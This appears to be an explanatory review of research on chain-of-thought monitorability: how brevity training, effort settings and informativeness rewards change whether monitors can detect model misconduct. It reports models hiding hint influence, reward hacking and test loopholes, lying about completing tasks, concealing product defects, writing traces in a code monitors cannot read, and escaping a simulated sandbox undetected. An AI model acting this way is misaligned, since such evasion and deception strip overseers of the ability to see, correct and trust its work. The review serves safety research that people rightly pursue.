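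Brevity training also made some models easier to sway. When Qwen3-4B was trained with 512 tokens requested, the claim about colleagues raised its rate of choosing the wrong option by 31 percentage points, up from 21 before training. When Olmo3-7B was trained with the group length reward, the claim about what doctors diagnose most often raised its rate by 39 points, up from 25. Qwen3-8B changed much less, and no model became noticeably easier to sway on the sycophancy test. An overseer would have more influenced answers to catch from the affected models, even if each answer were as easy to detect as before.

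A stronger influence also lowers the monitorability score directly, because the monitor has to flag a larger share of answers for a full score. Suppose a model picks the suggested wrong option 10% of the time without the planted sentence, and a monitor flags 60% of the answers that match the suggestion. If the sentence raises that rate by 21 percentage points, the detection part of the score is 0.89. If it raises the rate by 31 points, the same monitor scores 0.79. Part of the drop on Qwen3-4B could therefore reflect a more suggestible model rather than a less open one, but the content of its traces also changed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

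### Compression or method

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends on how much training compresses a model's reasoning relative to its original length, rather than on how many tokens remain. They cite a correlation of 0.68 between compression and the drop in score, as well as comparisons between models. With 512 tokens requested, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 on the medical questions, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

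The method of compression may affect monitorability as much as the amount. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux, the group length reward cut Olmo3-7B's reasoning to 590 tokens, while L1 with the 512-token request left it at 783. Yet only L1 caused the large loss of monitorability on the medical questions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the order of the lengths could be different on the medical questions. L1 also differs from the other two methods in ways that could matter. It sets a length regardless of what the question needs, it reduced accuracy much more, and it puts a request for brevity in the prompt when the model is in use. The largest losses therefore reflect both the training and a very tight length request.

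This helps reconcile the results with the hint study from earlier in 2026. Both studies trained a version of Qwen3-4B, and both required the trace to give the planted influence as a reason, so a difference in definition can't explain why one found an improvement and the other a loss. The hint study's reward compared correct responses within a group, so the group length reward is its closest match. At its strongest, compression in the hint study left about 15% of the original output length, and the group length reward left 16% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning on MATH-500. At that level, the hint study found more disclosure and the other study found little change. The clear harm came with L1's tightest request, which left only 8%.

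The findings still disagree somewhat, since one is little change and the other is an increase. The studies used different planted influences and different questions. MMLU covers general knowledge, while the other test covers only medicine. The hint study has the better control because it included models trained without the penalty. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cover a wider range of methods and use a measure that also counts false alarms. Arora and Zanette's result deserves the least weight as evidence about monitoring. They found a decline by their definition, but a mention of the hint can be a denial of its influence, and one of their two models had only 1.5 billion parameters.

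Not all experiments on length penalties fit this pattern. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because simple word counters rely on spaces, which Chinese doesn't put between words. This would not hinder a monitor that reads Chinese, but it would make the whole trace unreadable to a person who doesn't.

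The models in the hint study and the October comparison had at most eight billion parameters, and nothing in their training gave them a reason to hide what influenced their answers. The tests therefore measure side effects of brevity in models with no incentive to conceal anything. They also use single questions, whereas overseers worry most about agents that take many steps towards a hidden goal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that adds a secret harmful task to a long piece of ordinary work, but the models they could train were too weak for it. In preliminary runs, even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough to test whether a monitor would catch them.

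## Reasoning length and monitorability in large models

The models in those experiments had at most eight billion parameters, and few organisations can afford to train a frontier model both with and without a length reward. Most of the evidence on larger models is therefore observational. Guan and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that OpenAI's models are generally easier to monitor when they write longer chains of thought. But the models and tasks with longer reasoning also differ in other ways, and newer models are harder to monitor for reasons that may have little to do with length.

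### Reasoning effort

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that changes how much they reason before answering. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini at several effort levels and found that monitorability, again measured by g-mean², tended to rise with the length of the chain of thought. It was fairly high at medium and high effort but generally low for short chains, where a monitor could easily miss the behaviour it was meant to detect.

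Monitorability also depended on factors other than length. The researchers compared models from other developers as well, on the tests that don't involve tools. o3-mini offered the best trade-off between trace length and monitorability, followed by GPT-5 Thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores when the monitor read the model's reasoning, but did relatively well when the monitor saw only its answers. Using OpenAI monitors may have put the other developers' models at a disadvantage.

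An effort setting also differs from a length reward because it changes how much a model writes without retraining it. Asking a model to reason briefly may not change its habit of mentioning what influenced it, but training it to be brief could remove or strengthen that habit. Guan and colleagues point out that the operator currently chooses the effort level and could also choose a smaller model that reasons for longer.

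### Why length may not be the cause

Tasks differ in how much written reasoning they require, and this affects both length and monitorability. In OpenAI's tests of misbehaviour, most of the missed cases that Guan and colleagues examined seemed to be labelling errors. The exception was a set of tasks that the model couldn't complete because a tool or vital information was missing, where the monitor missed cases of the model lying about having finished. The model has no need to write about such a lie because it takes no planning, whereas complicated sabotage needs planning, which makes the trace longer and more revealing.

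The effort level can also change which responses count towards the score. Process evaluations, which look for a known solution method in the trace, count only the problems the model solves. Suppose a test has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and the monitor finds the method in 60% of correct solutions to easy problems and 90% of correct solutions to hard ones. At low effort, the model solves all the easy problems and 10 hard ones, so the monitor succeeds on 39 of 60, or 65%. At high effort, the model still solves all the easy problems but also solves 40 hard ones, so the monitor succeeds on 66 of 90, or 73%. The score rises even though the traces for each kind of problem are no more informative.

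Hint tests have a related problem, since a monitor's detection score can rise with reasoning effort even if it flags the same share of hinted answers. Suppose that at low effort, a hint raises the rate of the hinted answer from 10% to 50%. The hint must then have caused at least 80% of those answers, and a monitor that flags 60% of them gets a detection score of 0.75. If the model relies more on its own reasoning at high effort, the hint might raise the rate only from 10% to 20%. The hint must then have caused at least half of the hinted answers, so a monitor that flags 60% of them gets the maximum score.

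These complications help explain how OpenAI's result can be compatible with Anthropic's 2025 hint test, in which traces that left out the hint were longer on average. Anthropic compared traces that mentioned the hint with traces that didn't, while OpenAI compared effort levels. Both patterns appear in the same model in the invented example below.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that mention the hint | 40%, averaging 500 tokens | 70%, averaging 3,000 tokens |
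| Traces that omit the hint | 60%, averaging 800 tokens | 30%, averaging 4,000 tokens |
| Average length of all traces | 680 tokens | 3,300 tokens |

At each effort level, traces that omit the hint are longer than those that mention it. But high effort produces longer traces overall and more mentions of the hint, so a developer can't infer from the averages that longer traces are easier to monitor at a given effort level.

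In the small-model experiments, asking for longer reasoning had mixed effects on monitorability. Requesting the longest traces with L1 made Qwen3-8B's reasoning less useful to the predictors, but requesting the shortest reduced monitorability the most on the medical questions. A model may need a certain number of tokens to explain its reasoning, but tokens beyond that don't necessarily contain anything a monitor can use.

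### Two large training runs

Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability during the reinforcement learning of early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a coding model. In both runs, average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then mostly held steady, although it fell markedly in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. These changes largely tracked changes in the number of reasoning tokens.

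Training on final answers could make reasoning more monitorable at first. Without direct pressure on the style or content of its reasoning, a model gains nothing by hiding relevant information, and writing it down may help solve the task. If the model learns to work through problems in more detail, the monitor has more information to use.

The similar curves for reasoning length and monitorability only suggest that one affects the other, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate. The middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run is somewhat better evidence, because length and monitorability both fell there, which is less common than a rise.

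During the o3 run, monitorability fell on two sets of multiple-choice questions with hints, GPQA and DAFT, while it rose on most other tests. Guan and colleagues think this is probably because the model used fewer reasoning tokens on these two sets as training went on. A general change in the model's openness would not easily explain why scores fell on only some tests, since all the scores come from the same versions of the model. But if o3 had become better at these questions, it would have needed less written reasoning, and that could have lowered both length and monitorability.

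Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but stress that they studied only two runs. They still expect reinforcement learning to teach models to compress their reasoning in principle, because ordinary language isn't the most compact way to record a calculation. A length penalty also encourages a model to leave out anything it doesn't need for the answer, and a maximum context length can have a similar effect. Rewards based on the content of the reasoning pose a different danger, because they can directly teach a model to hide what they penalise.

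The two runs can't show how much a length penalty matters, because neither has a counterpart that differs only in its penalty. The steady scores show that large-scale reinforcement learning can leave monitorability largely intact, but not how strong a length penalty would have to be to change that.

### Early gains that depend on the training data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether the early rise in monitorability is a general effect of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They call it a "free gift" because the reward covers only accuracy and format, so any gain in monitorability is a by-product. Their models are small, but they varied the training data, which was not possible with OpenAI's two runs.

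The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 800 steps. They trained separate versions on maths, programming, science and instruction-following tasks. In instruction-following tasks, the answer must meet stated requirements, such as a certain number of paragraphs. They trained another version on all four kinds of data, and one on everything except instruction following.

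Most of the monitorability tests used hints, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the monitor. The researchers dropped tests in which the hint changed the model's behaviour in fewer than 5% of cases. The table shows gains in g-mean² averaged over both models on science, programming and some general-knowledge tests. The early gain is the increase from the starting score to the best score in the first 300 steps. The late gain is any further increase over that early peak.

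| Training data | Early gain, steps 0–300 | Late gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Xiong and colleagues calculate the early gain in a way that somewhat overstates it. Picking the best of several noisy scores produces an apparent gain even if the model hasn't changed. With five checkpoints and random errors of about 0.03, for example, the best score would be about 0.035 above the true value on average. This could explain much of the gain from science data but not most of the gain from instruction following.

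Some losses don't show up in the averages. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions, and much more on programming questions and on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reliably make a model easier to monitor, even on the kind of task used in training.

Adding instruction-following data later in training also helped. The researchers first trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B reached a peak g-mean² of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the version trained without instruction-following data. The smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. These models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. For Qwen3-4B, the two-stage method was barely better than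 mixing all the data from the start, which gave 0.633.

Instruction-following data might also make a model's reasoning more controllable, a drawback that these scores wouldn't show. A developer who uses this data to improve monitorability would need to measure controllability as well.

Better performance did not explain the gains in monitorability. For the smaller model, accuracy and monitorability rose together on maths but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between them was negative on maths and more strongly positive on programming.

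### More consistent responses and more attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to two changes inside the models. The first is lower entropy, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a narrower set of responses. A simplified calculation shows how this can affect disclosure. Suppose a model mentions a hint with probability $p$, and training sharpens its choice between mentioning and omitting the hint by raising both probabilities to a power $k$:

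$$p'=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With $k=3$, training would raise a 60% rate of mentioning the hint to 77% and lower a 40% rate to 23%. This sharpening amplifies whichever habit is already more common, so it could improve monitorability with one model or dataset and reduce it with another. Real training also changes which habits earn more reward, and the formula doesn't include this effect.

This explanation fits the finding that brevity training often made small models' answers less consistent, and their traces then became less useful for predicting their decisions. But the two studies used different measures, and consistency alone doesn't make a trace informative, since a model that always leaves out the hint is also consistent.

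The second change is in attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a Transformer gives to each earlier token. In model versions with higher monitorability, the reasoning and the answer both attended more to the prompt, and the answer often attended less to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues therefore conclude that the gains in monitorability did not come from the answer depending more on the written reasoning.

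A hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to the prompt is more likely to mention it. The monitor can then detect the hint's influence even if the hint also affects the answer directly, without passing through the reasoning. But a model that forms a harmful plan for reasons that don't appear in the prompt might not become any easier to monitor. The evidence for both mechanisms also consists of correlations across training checkpoints, so it doesn't prove that either change caused the gains.

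Xiong and colleagues also trained versions on maths, varying the limit on response length and the difficulty of the problems. Allowing longer responses in training sometimes improved performance but reduced the gain in monitorability, which suggests that longer reasoning does not always help a monitor. Problems of medium difficulty produced a larger gain than very hard ones, which produced almost none.

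Harder test questions also had consistently lower monitorability, whereas hard problems in the earlier example made the model's reasoning show its method more often. A hard problem may require more written reasoning about the solution without making that reasoning more likely to show that the answer came from a hint. The effect of difficulty depends on what the monitor is looking for, so an average score over many tests can hide opposite trends.

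### Reasoning without writing it down

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what affects monitorability from pretraining onwards. It used the two indirect measures described earlier, controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The researchers found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve controllability.

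They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

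Models with lower perplexity could also be better at unwritten reasoning, because ordinary text often states a result without the working. To predict "37" in "the twelfth prime number is 37", a model has to remember the fact or work it out internally. A model that gets better at predicting such sentences may also learn to do more steps without writing them down.

draganover, whose evidence for this link is a strong correlation, asks all frontier developers to publish how the two are related in their models, as OpenAI has done. But developers usually lower perplexity with larger models, more data and better training methods, any of which might affect unwritten reasoning in other ways. For oversight the distinction may not matter much, because the same investments that make models more capable would still make their reasoning less visible.

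Architecture can add to the effect, and GPT-6 Astra's reported looped design may do so. A 60-layer Transformer performs 60 layer computations in sequence for each token. A looped version that passes through those layers four times performs 240, so it can complete a longer series of dependent steps before it writes anything.

AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. The trends that Taylor and colleagues reported in December, from pre-release model tests, fit that warning. GPT-6 Astra's large improvement on maths problems without written working also fits OpenAI's account. But the result can't show how much of the improvement came from better pretraining and how much from a new architecture, since a new model can differ from earlier ones in both.

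AISI also tested monitors that see a model's actions but none of its reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the institute asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while such a monitor watched. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unreleased model code-named DERWENT.

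Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so its undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another and let it read both the actions and the reasoning. A monitor with the full record might have caught more escapes. Still, the experiment shows that monitoring actions can't be relied on to compensate for a less informative trace.

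### How much of the decline length objectives could explain

No published study measures how much length objectives, pretraining and architecture each contributed to the decline in monitorability, so there is no basis for giving percentages. The different kinds of evidence do suggest where length objectives could have contributed.

Length rewards did not directly affect the sandbox results, because the monitor never saw the reasoning. Models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning seems to come mainly from pretraining and architecture, the two causes that OpenAI's study identifies. A length reward could strengthen that ability by rewarding a model for doing more steps internally, but none of the length experiments has shown this in a large model.

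Length objectives could matter more for what the traces contain. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a drop in incriminating information in the traces. A length penalty could cause this, and so could a greater ability to plan without writing. In the small-model tests, most forms of brevity training did little damage to monitorability. If large models respond similarly, a moderate length reward would be more likely to explain a small decline than a large one. That is a substantial assumption, because the small models had no incentive to hide anything and could do much less without written reasoning.

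Comparing old and new models at equal trace lengths would help, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of a length reward. A new model may write less because training penalised long responses or because its architecture lets it solve the task in fewer written steps. A length reward can also change the content of traces without changing their length, as it did in the hint experiments with Qwen3-4B.

To separate these causes, a developer would need to train the same new base model with and without the length reward. Suppose an older model trained without such a reward has a g-mean² of 0.80, and the new model scores 0.70 without the length reward and 0.66 with it. The length reward then accounts for 0.04 of the total decline of 0.14, or nearly 30%. The other 0.10 comes from pretraining, architecture and any other changes between the two models. The developer could use less compute by running the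 comparison on a smaller version of the new model, although the proportions might change with size.

Developers already have some reason to collect such evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability and co-wrote a 2025 position paper calling for monitorability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file such evaluations with the EU's AI Office. If a filing gave only an overall monitorability score, the AI Office could not tell how length objectives had affected it. The office would also need to know how long the traces were and whether training had rewarded the model for shortening them.

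## Ways to keep shorter reasoning monitorable

A reward for correct, brief responses does not encourage a model to keep text that only a monitor needs. Developers can add a second reward for reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model is about to do, or they can change how they run the model instead of how they train it. But the second reward puts training pressure on the reasoning, which frontier developers generally try to avoid because it can teach a model to hide things.

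### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model hard-codes the answers to the visible tests in half of its programs and writes a general solution in the other half. A reader who sees just the prompt can only guess which it will do. If the trace always reveals which, the mutual information is one bit, or about 0.69 nats. If the traces read the same in both cases, it is zero.

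Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, had already shown how to estimate this from the groups of responses that GRPO samples anyway. The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ the trace, $o_i$ the output, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens and $n$ the number of responses. The reward is high if the output is likelier after its own trace than after the others. Take a one-token output with a probability of 0.8 after two of four traces, including its own, and 0.2 after the other two. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If all four traces gave it the same probability, the reward would be zero.

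The formula does not rate the content of a trace, so a trace that plans to hard-code the tests scores well if the program then hard-codes them. The method needs no extra responses, but the model has to score every output after every trace, which means 64 scores for a group of eight responses.

The full objective is

$$\max_\theta\ R_{\text{MI}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x,z)\big)\le\epsilon$$

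$R_{\text{MI}}$ concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the traces. The most informative quarter of each group all get the same reward, so the model gains nothing by making them more informative. The constraint limits how far the output after a trace can move from what the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, would have written after the same trace. $D_{\chi^2}$ measures that distance, and a larger $\epsilon$ allows more change.

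Without the constraint, a model could earn the reward with a private code, for example by opening with "Well" whenever it is going to answer C. The constraint discourages this code because the starting model wouldn't treat "Well" as a sign of C. The model can still change which traces it writes.

### Restoring a compressed model

To test the method, the researchers first shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When all eight responses to a science question were correct, those longer than the median received less reward, and the longest received none. After 200 training steps, they trained the model with the new objective, which does not reward correct answers.

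A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. The table shows this score and the median number of reasoning tokens, with $\epsilon=1$ for the restored model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the AIME column combines the 2024 and 2025 exams.

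| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.79, 881 | 3.96, 258 | 3.87, 2,646 |
| Compressed for 200 steps | 3.48, 261 | 3.87, 89 | 3.63, 1,255 |
| Compressed for 200 steps, then restored | 3.66, 384 | 3.91, 119 | 3.69, 1,637 |
| Compressed for 100 steps only | 3.62, 367 | 3.91, 115 | 3.73, 1,583 |

On GPQA Diamond, the new stage recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro while keeping 82% of the savings, and 24% on the AIME while keeping 73%.

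The last row of the table shows that a model compressed for only half as long had almost the same scores and lengths as the restored one, without the extra training. The restored model did better on GPQA when the researchers counted only the worst of four traces per question (3.44 against 3.34), but this advantage nearly disappeared on the other two tests. A developer who still controls the length penalty might therefore do as well by applying it for less time. The extra training is more useful for a model that someone has already compressed.

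Accuracy followed a similar pattern. On the AIME, compression lowered it from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the new stage raised it to 64.2%, compared with 60.8% for the model compressed for 100 steps. In one problem, the compressed model counted two solutions at the ends of an interval that excluded them and answered 150. The restored model checked the endpoints and got the correct answer, 149. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by one to two points but stayed below the original model's.

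The researchers also tried rewarding the compressed model for every reasoning token. This raised the score more than the new objective did on all three tests, recovering about 70% of the loss, but it kept less than half of the token savings on MMLU-Pro and the AIME. Much of the score evidently reflects the amount of text. In an earlier draft that contained a version of this experiment, Anwar and colleagues acknowledged that reasoning got longer in every such run. They saw a possible "fundamental tension" between monitorability and efficiency.

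### Gains without longer traces

Two other evaluations measure whether a monitor can detect misconduct, and trace length explains much less of their results. In the first, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass two visible tests on simple Python problems while evading a monitor. The trained model cheated in 86% of its programs, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating.

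| Training after that | Reasoning tokens | Cheating | Fully correct programs | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full objective | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Informativeness reward, no constraint | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The monitor caught almost ten times as much of the cheating with traces trained to be informative as with traces of the same length trained to be long, but it still missed most of the cheating. Its results on the informative traces correspond to a g-mean² of about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

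The second test used a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from invented company documents to deny product defects and to keep the denial out of its reasoning. Further training with the full objective reduced denials from 56% to 25% of cases with a defect and raised the share of denials that the monitor detected from 40% to 93%. The traces stayed at about 120 tokens. Rewarding longer traces tripled their length but left detection at 39%. This is the paper's best evidence that a short trace can become more useful to a monitor without getting longer.

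Much of the improvement in both tests came from better behaviour, which the objective doesn't require. *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls this "replacement", because the model switches to a different combination of reasoning and output. It uses "revelation" for cases where the model behaves as before but its reasoning shows what it is doing. An open trace may have been easier for the coding model to produce with a correct program than with a cheating one. Revelation also contributed, since the monitor caught more of the cheating on problems where the starting model had cheated.

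### When a monitor can succeed

Anwar and colleagues' theory explains what an informative trace can and can't do for a monitor. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating. The gain $\delta$ is how much more accurate an ideal monitor is with the trace and the prompt than with the prompt alone. They prove that

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

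where $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the information the trace adds about the property once the prompt is known. With 0.02 nats of information, for example, even an ideal monitor can gain at most 20 percentage points. It is what remains of the trace's information about the whole output after subtracting the part that has nothing to do with the property:

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=I(O;Z\mid X)-I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$ A trace might reveal that a program will use recursion but not whether it will recognise the test inputs. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work.

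Real monitors add two kinds of error. A monitor may misread what the trace implies about the output, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the main problem with current models, and suggest using more capable monitors or letting monitors reason for longer. A model that monitors itself has no information gap by definition, even if its traces are unreadable to others. The monitor must be the same model, not just the same kind of model, as illustrated by the trouble Sullivan and Koller had with traces from separate training runs.

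The theory assumes that one could determine the property from the prompt and the output. These may not be enough to determine whether a hint influenced an answer, because the same answer can have different causes. If a professor's opinion makes a model answer A every time, the prompt already predicts the answer, so the objective does not reward mentioning the professor in the trace. The method therefore does not directly address the omissions that very short reasoning produced on the medical questions. In the closest test, on ethical judgments with a cue towards one answer, the researchers measured whether parts of the trace affected the answer, not whether the trace included a statement that the model had followed the cue.

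### Two rewards during reinforcement learning

Anwar and colleagues used the informativeness reward alongside the ordinary task reward, to prevent damage rather than repair it. The informativeness reward preserves information about the whole output, so developers don't need to decide in advance what to look for. Their second method preserves only what one fixed monitor needs to judge one property. A response earns +1 if the monitor's verdict is correct and −1 if it isn't, so every response needs a correct label. They treat this method as a benchmark for the first, which needs no labels.

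They tested both on tasks with a deliberate loophole. A coding task was graded on only two visible tests, and a maths task accepted any negative number as correct. A third task, translating theorems into the Lean proof language, accepted any translation that compiled, even a meaningless one. In some runs, the model also earned a reward for convincing a monitor that it wasn't cheating.

On the maths and Lean tasks, monitor accuracy dropped sharply even when the model had no reward for fooling the monitor. With that reward, accuracy fell further on all three tasks. One model reached 1/2 in its reasoning on a problem about melting snowballs, then answered −50. Adding the informativeness reward kept monitor accuracy high. On the coding and maths tasks, accuracy ended close to that of the method with labels, and cheating disappeared or never developed. Some cheating remained on the Lean task.

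These experiments also show that a judge can rate a detailed trace highly even when it misleads the monitor, so scores from the compression test need careful interpretation. On the maths task, rewarding the model for fooling the monitor raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27, nearly the 3.33 reached with the informativeness reward.

### Whether the reward teaches concealment

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a cautionary example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small run that put training pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

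*Monitorability Is Trainable* responds that its objective gives the model no particular monitor to evade, because it uses neither a monitor's verdicts nor labels for bad behaviour, and that its constraint discourages private codes. Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays monitorable either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding safe-looking outputs can make the reasoning look safe too, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. A developer who uses a length reward is also already putting pressure on the reasoning.

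Some of the evidence supports this reply. Given the retrained coding model's traces, the starting model solved 47.6% of the problems, against 48.2% for the retrained model itself, so the traces evidently kept their ordinary meaning. The restoration stage also had little effect on the model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its reasoning. After adjusting for length, compliance was 3.2% in the original GPT-OSS-120B, 6.1% after compression and 6.0% to 7.0% after restoration, so most of the increase came from compression.

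An experiment by Anwar and colleagues suggests the opposite. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. Without the informativeness reward, the model left out steps. With the reward, it stopped trying to deceive the monitor in one of five runs, and in three others it included mistakes that it knew to ignore but the monitor didn't. In the fifth run, it produced traces that the monitor couldn't decode. That run had the highest mutual information, although the model could no longer solve the equations. Because the reward is based on information that the model itself can read, the model can earn it by writing in a code that the monitor can't read.

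The constraint might have prevented the code, but this experiment didn't include it. The experiments that did include it didn't reward the model for evading a monitor during the new stage, so the defence hasn't been tested in the case that matters most. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

A model could also game the reward by stating its answer repeatedly. When Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favoured predictable answers, the share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. A judge classed only about 1% of the traces as deliberate gaming. In the compression test, removing the repeated answers barely changed the scores. The evidence supports the reply for a separate stage on a model with no incentive to hide anything,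 but not yet for a model that gains by hiding.

### Smaller models and follow-up questions

Guan and colleagues describe two options that need no new training objective. The first is to replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model can often nearly match the larger one's performance, and its longer reasoning is much easier to monitor. They call the loss of capability and the extra compute a "monitorability tax".

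Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses. If a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1,000 tokens and a 20-billion-parameter model needs 8,000, the smaller model uses 60% more computation, and the monitor has eight times as much to read. Using the smaller model therefore gives up short reasoning to get better oversight. It also can't help when a task needs the largest model at its highest effort.

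The exchange puts no training pressure on the reasoning, so the objection doesn't apply. It may work partly because a weaker base model can do less without writing out its reasoning, which fits the evidence draganover collected. If so, the benefit could shrink as small models improve.

The second option is to keep the original reasoning short, then ask the model follow-up questions after it responds and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies. Guan and colleagues found that this substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests, though they call the finding preliminary. Follow-up questions use extra tokens only when they are asked, so a developer could reserve them for risky actions or cases where the monitor is unsure.

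Follow-up questions can help monitor models trained for brevity if those models can report more about their decisions than they wrote down. The hint study is somewhat encouraging, since Qwen3-4B reported relying on a hint more readily after training with a length penalty. But an explanation given afterwards may be a guess, and a model that hid something the first time may hide it again. Asking questions doesn't train the model to change its reasoning as long as the replies don't affect the reward. If developers rewarded reassuring replies, the model could learn to give them regardless of what it had done.
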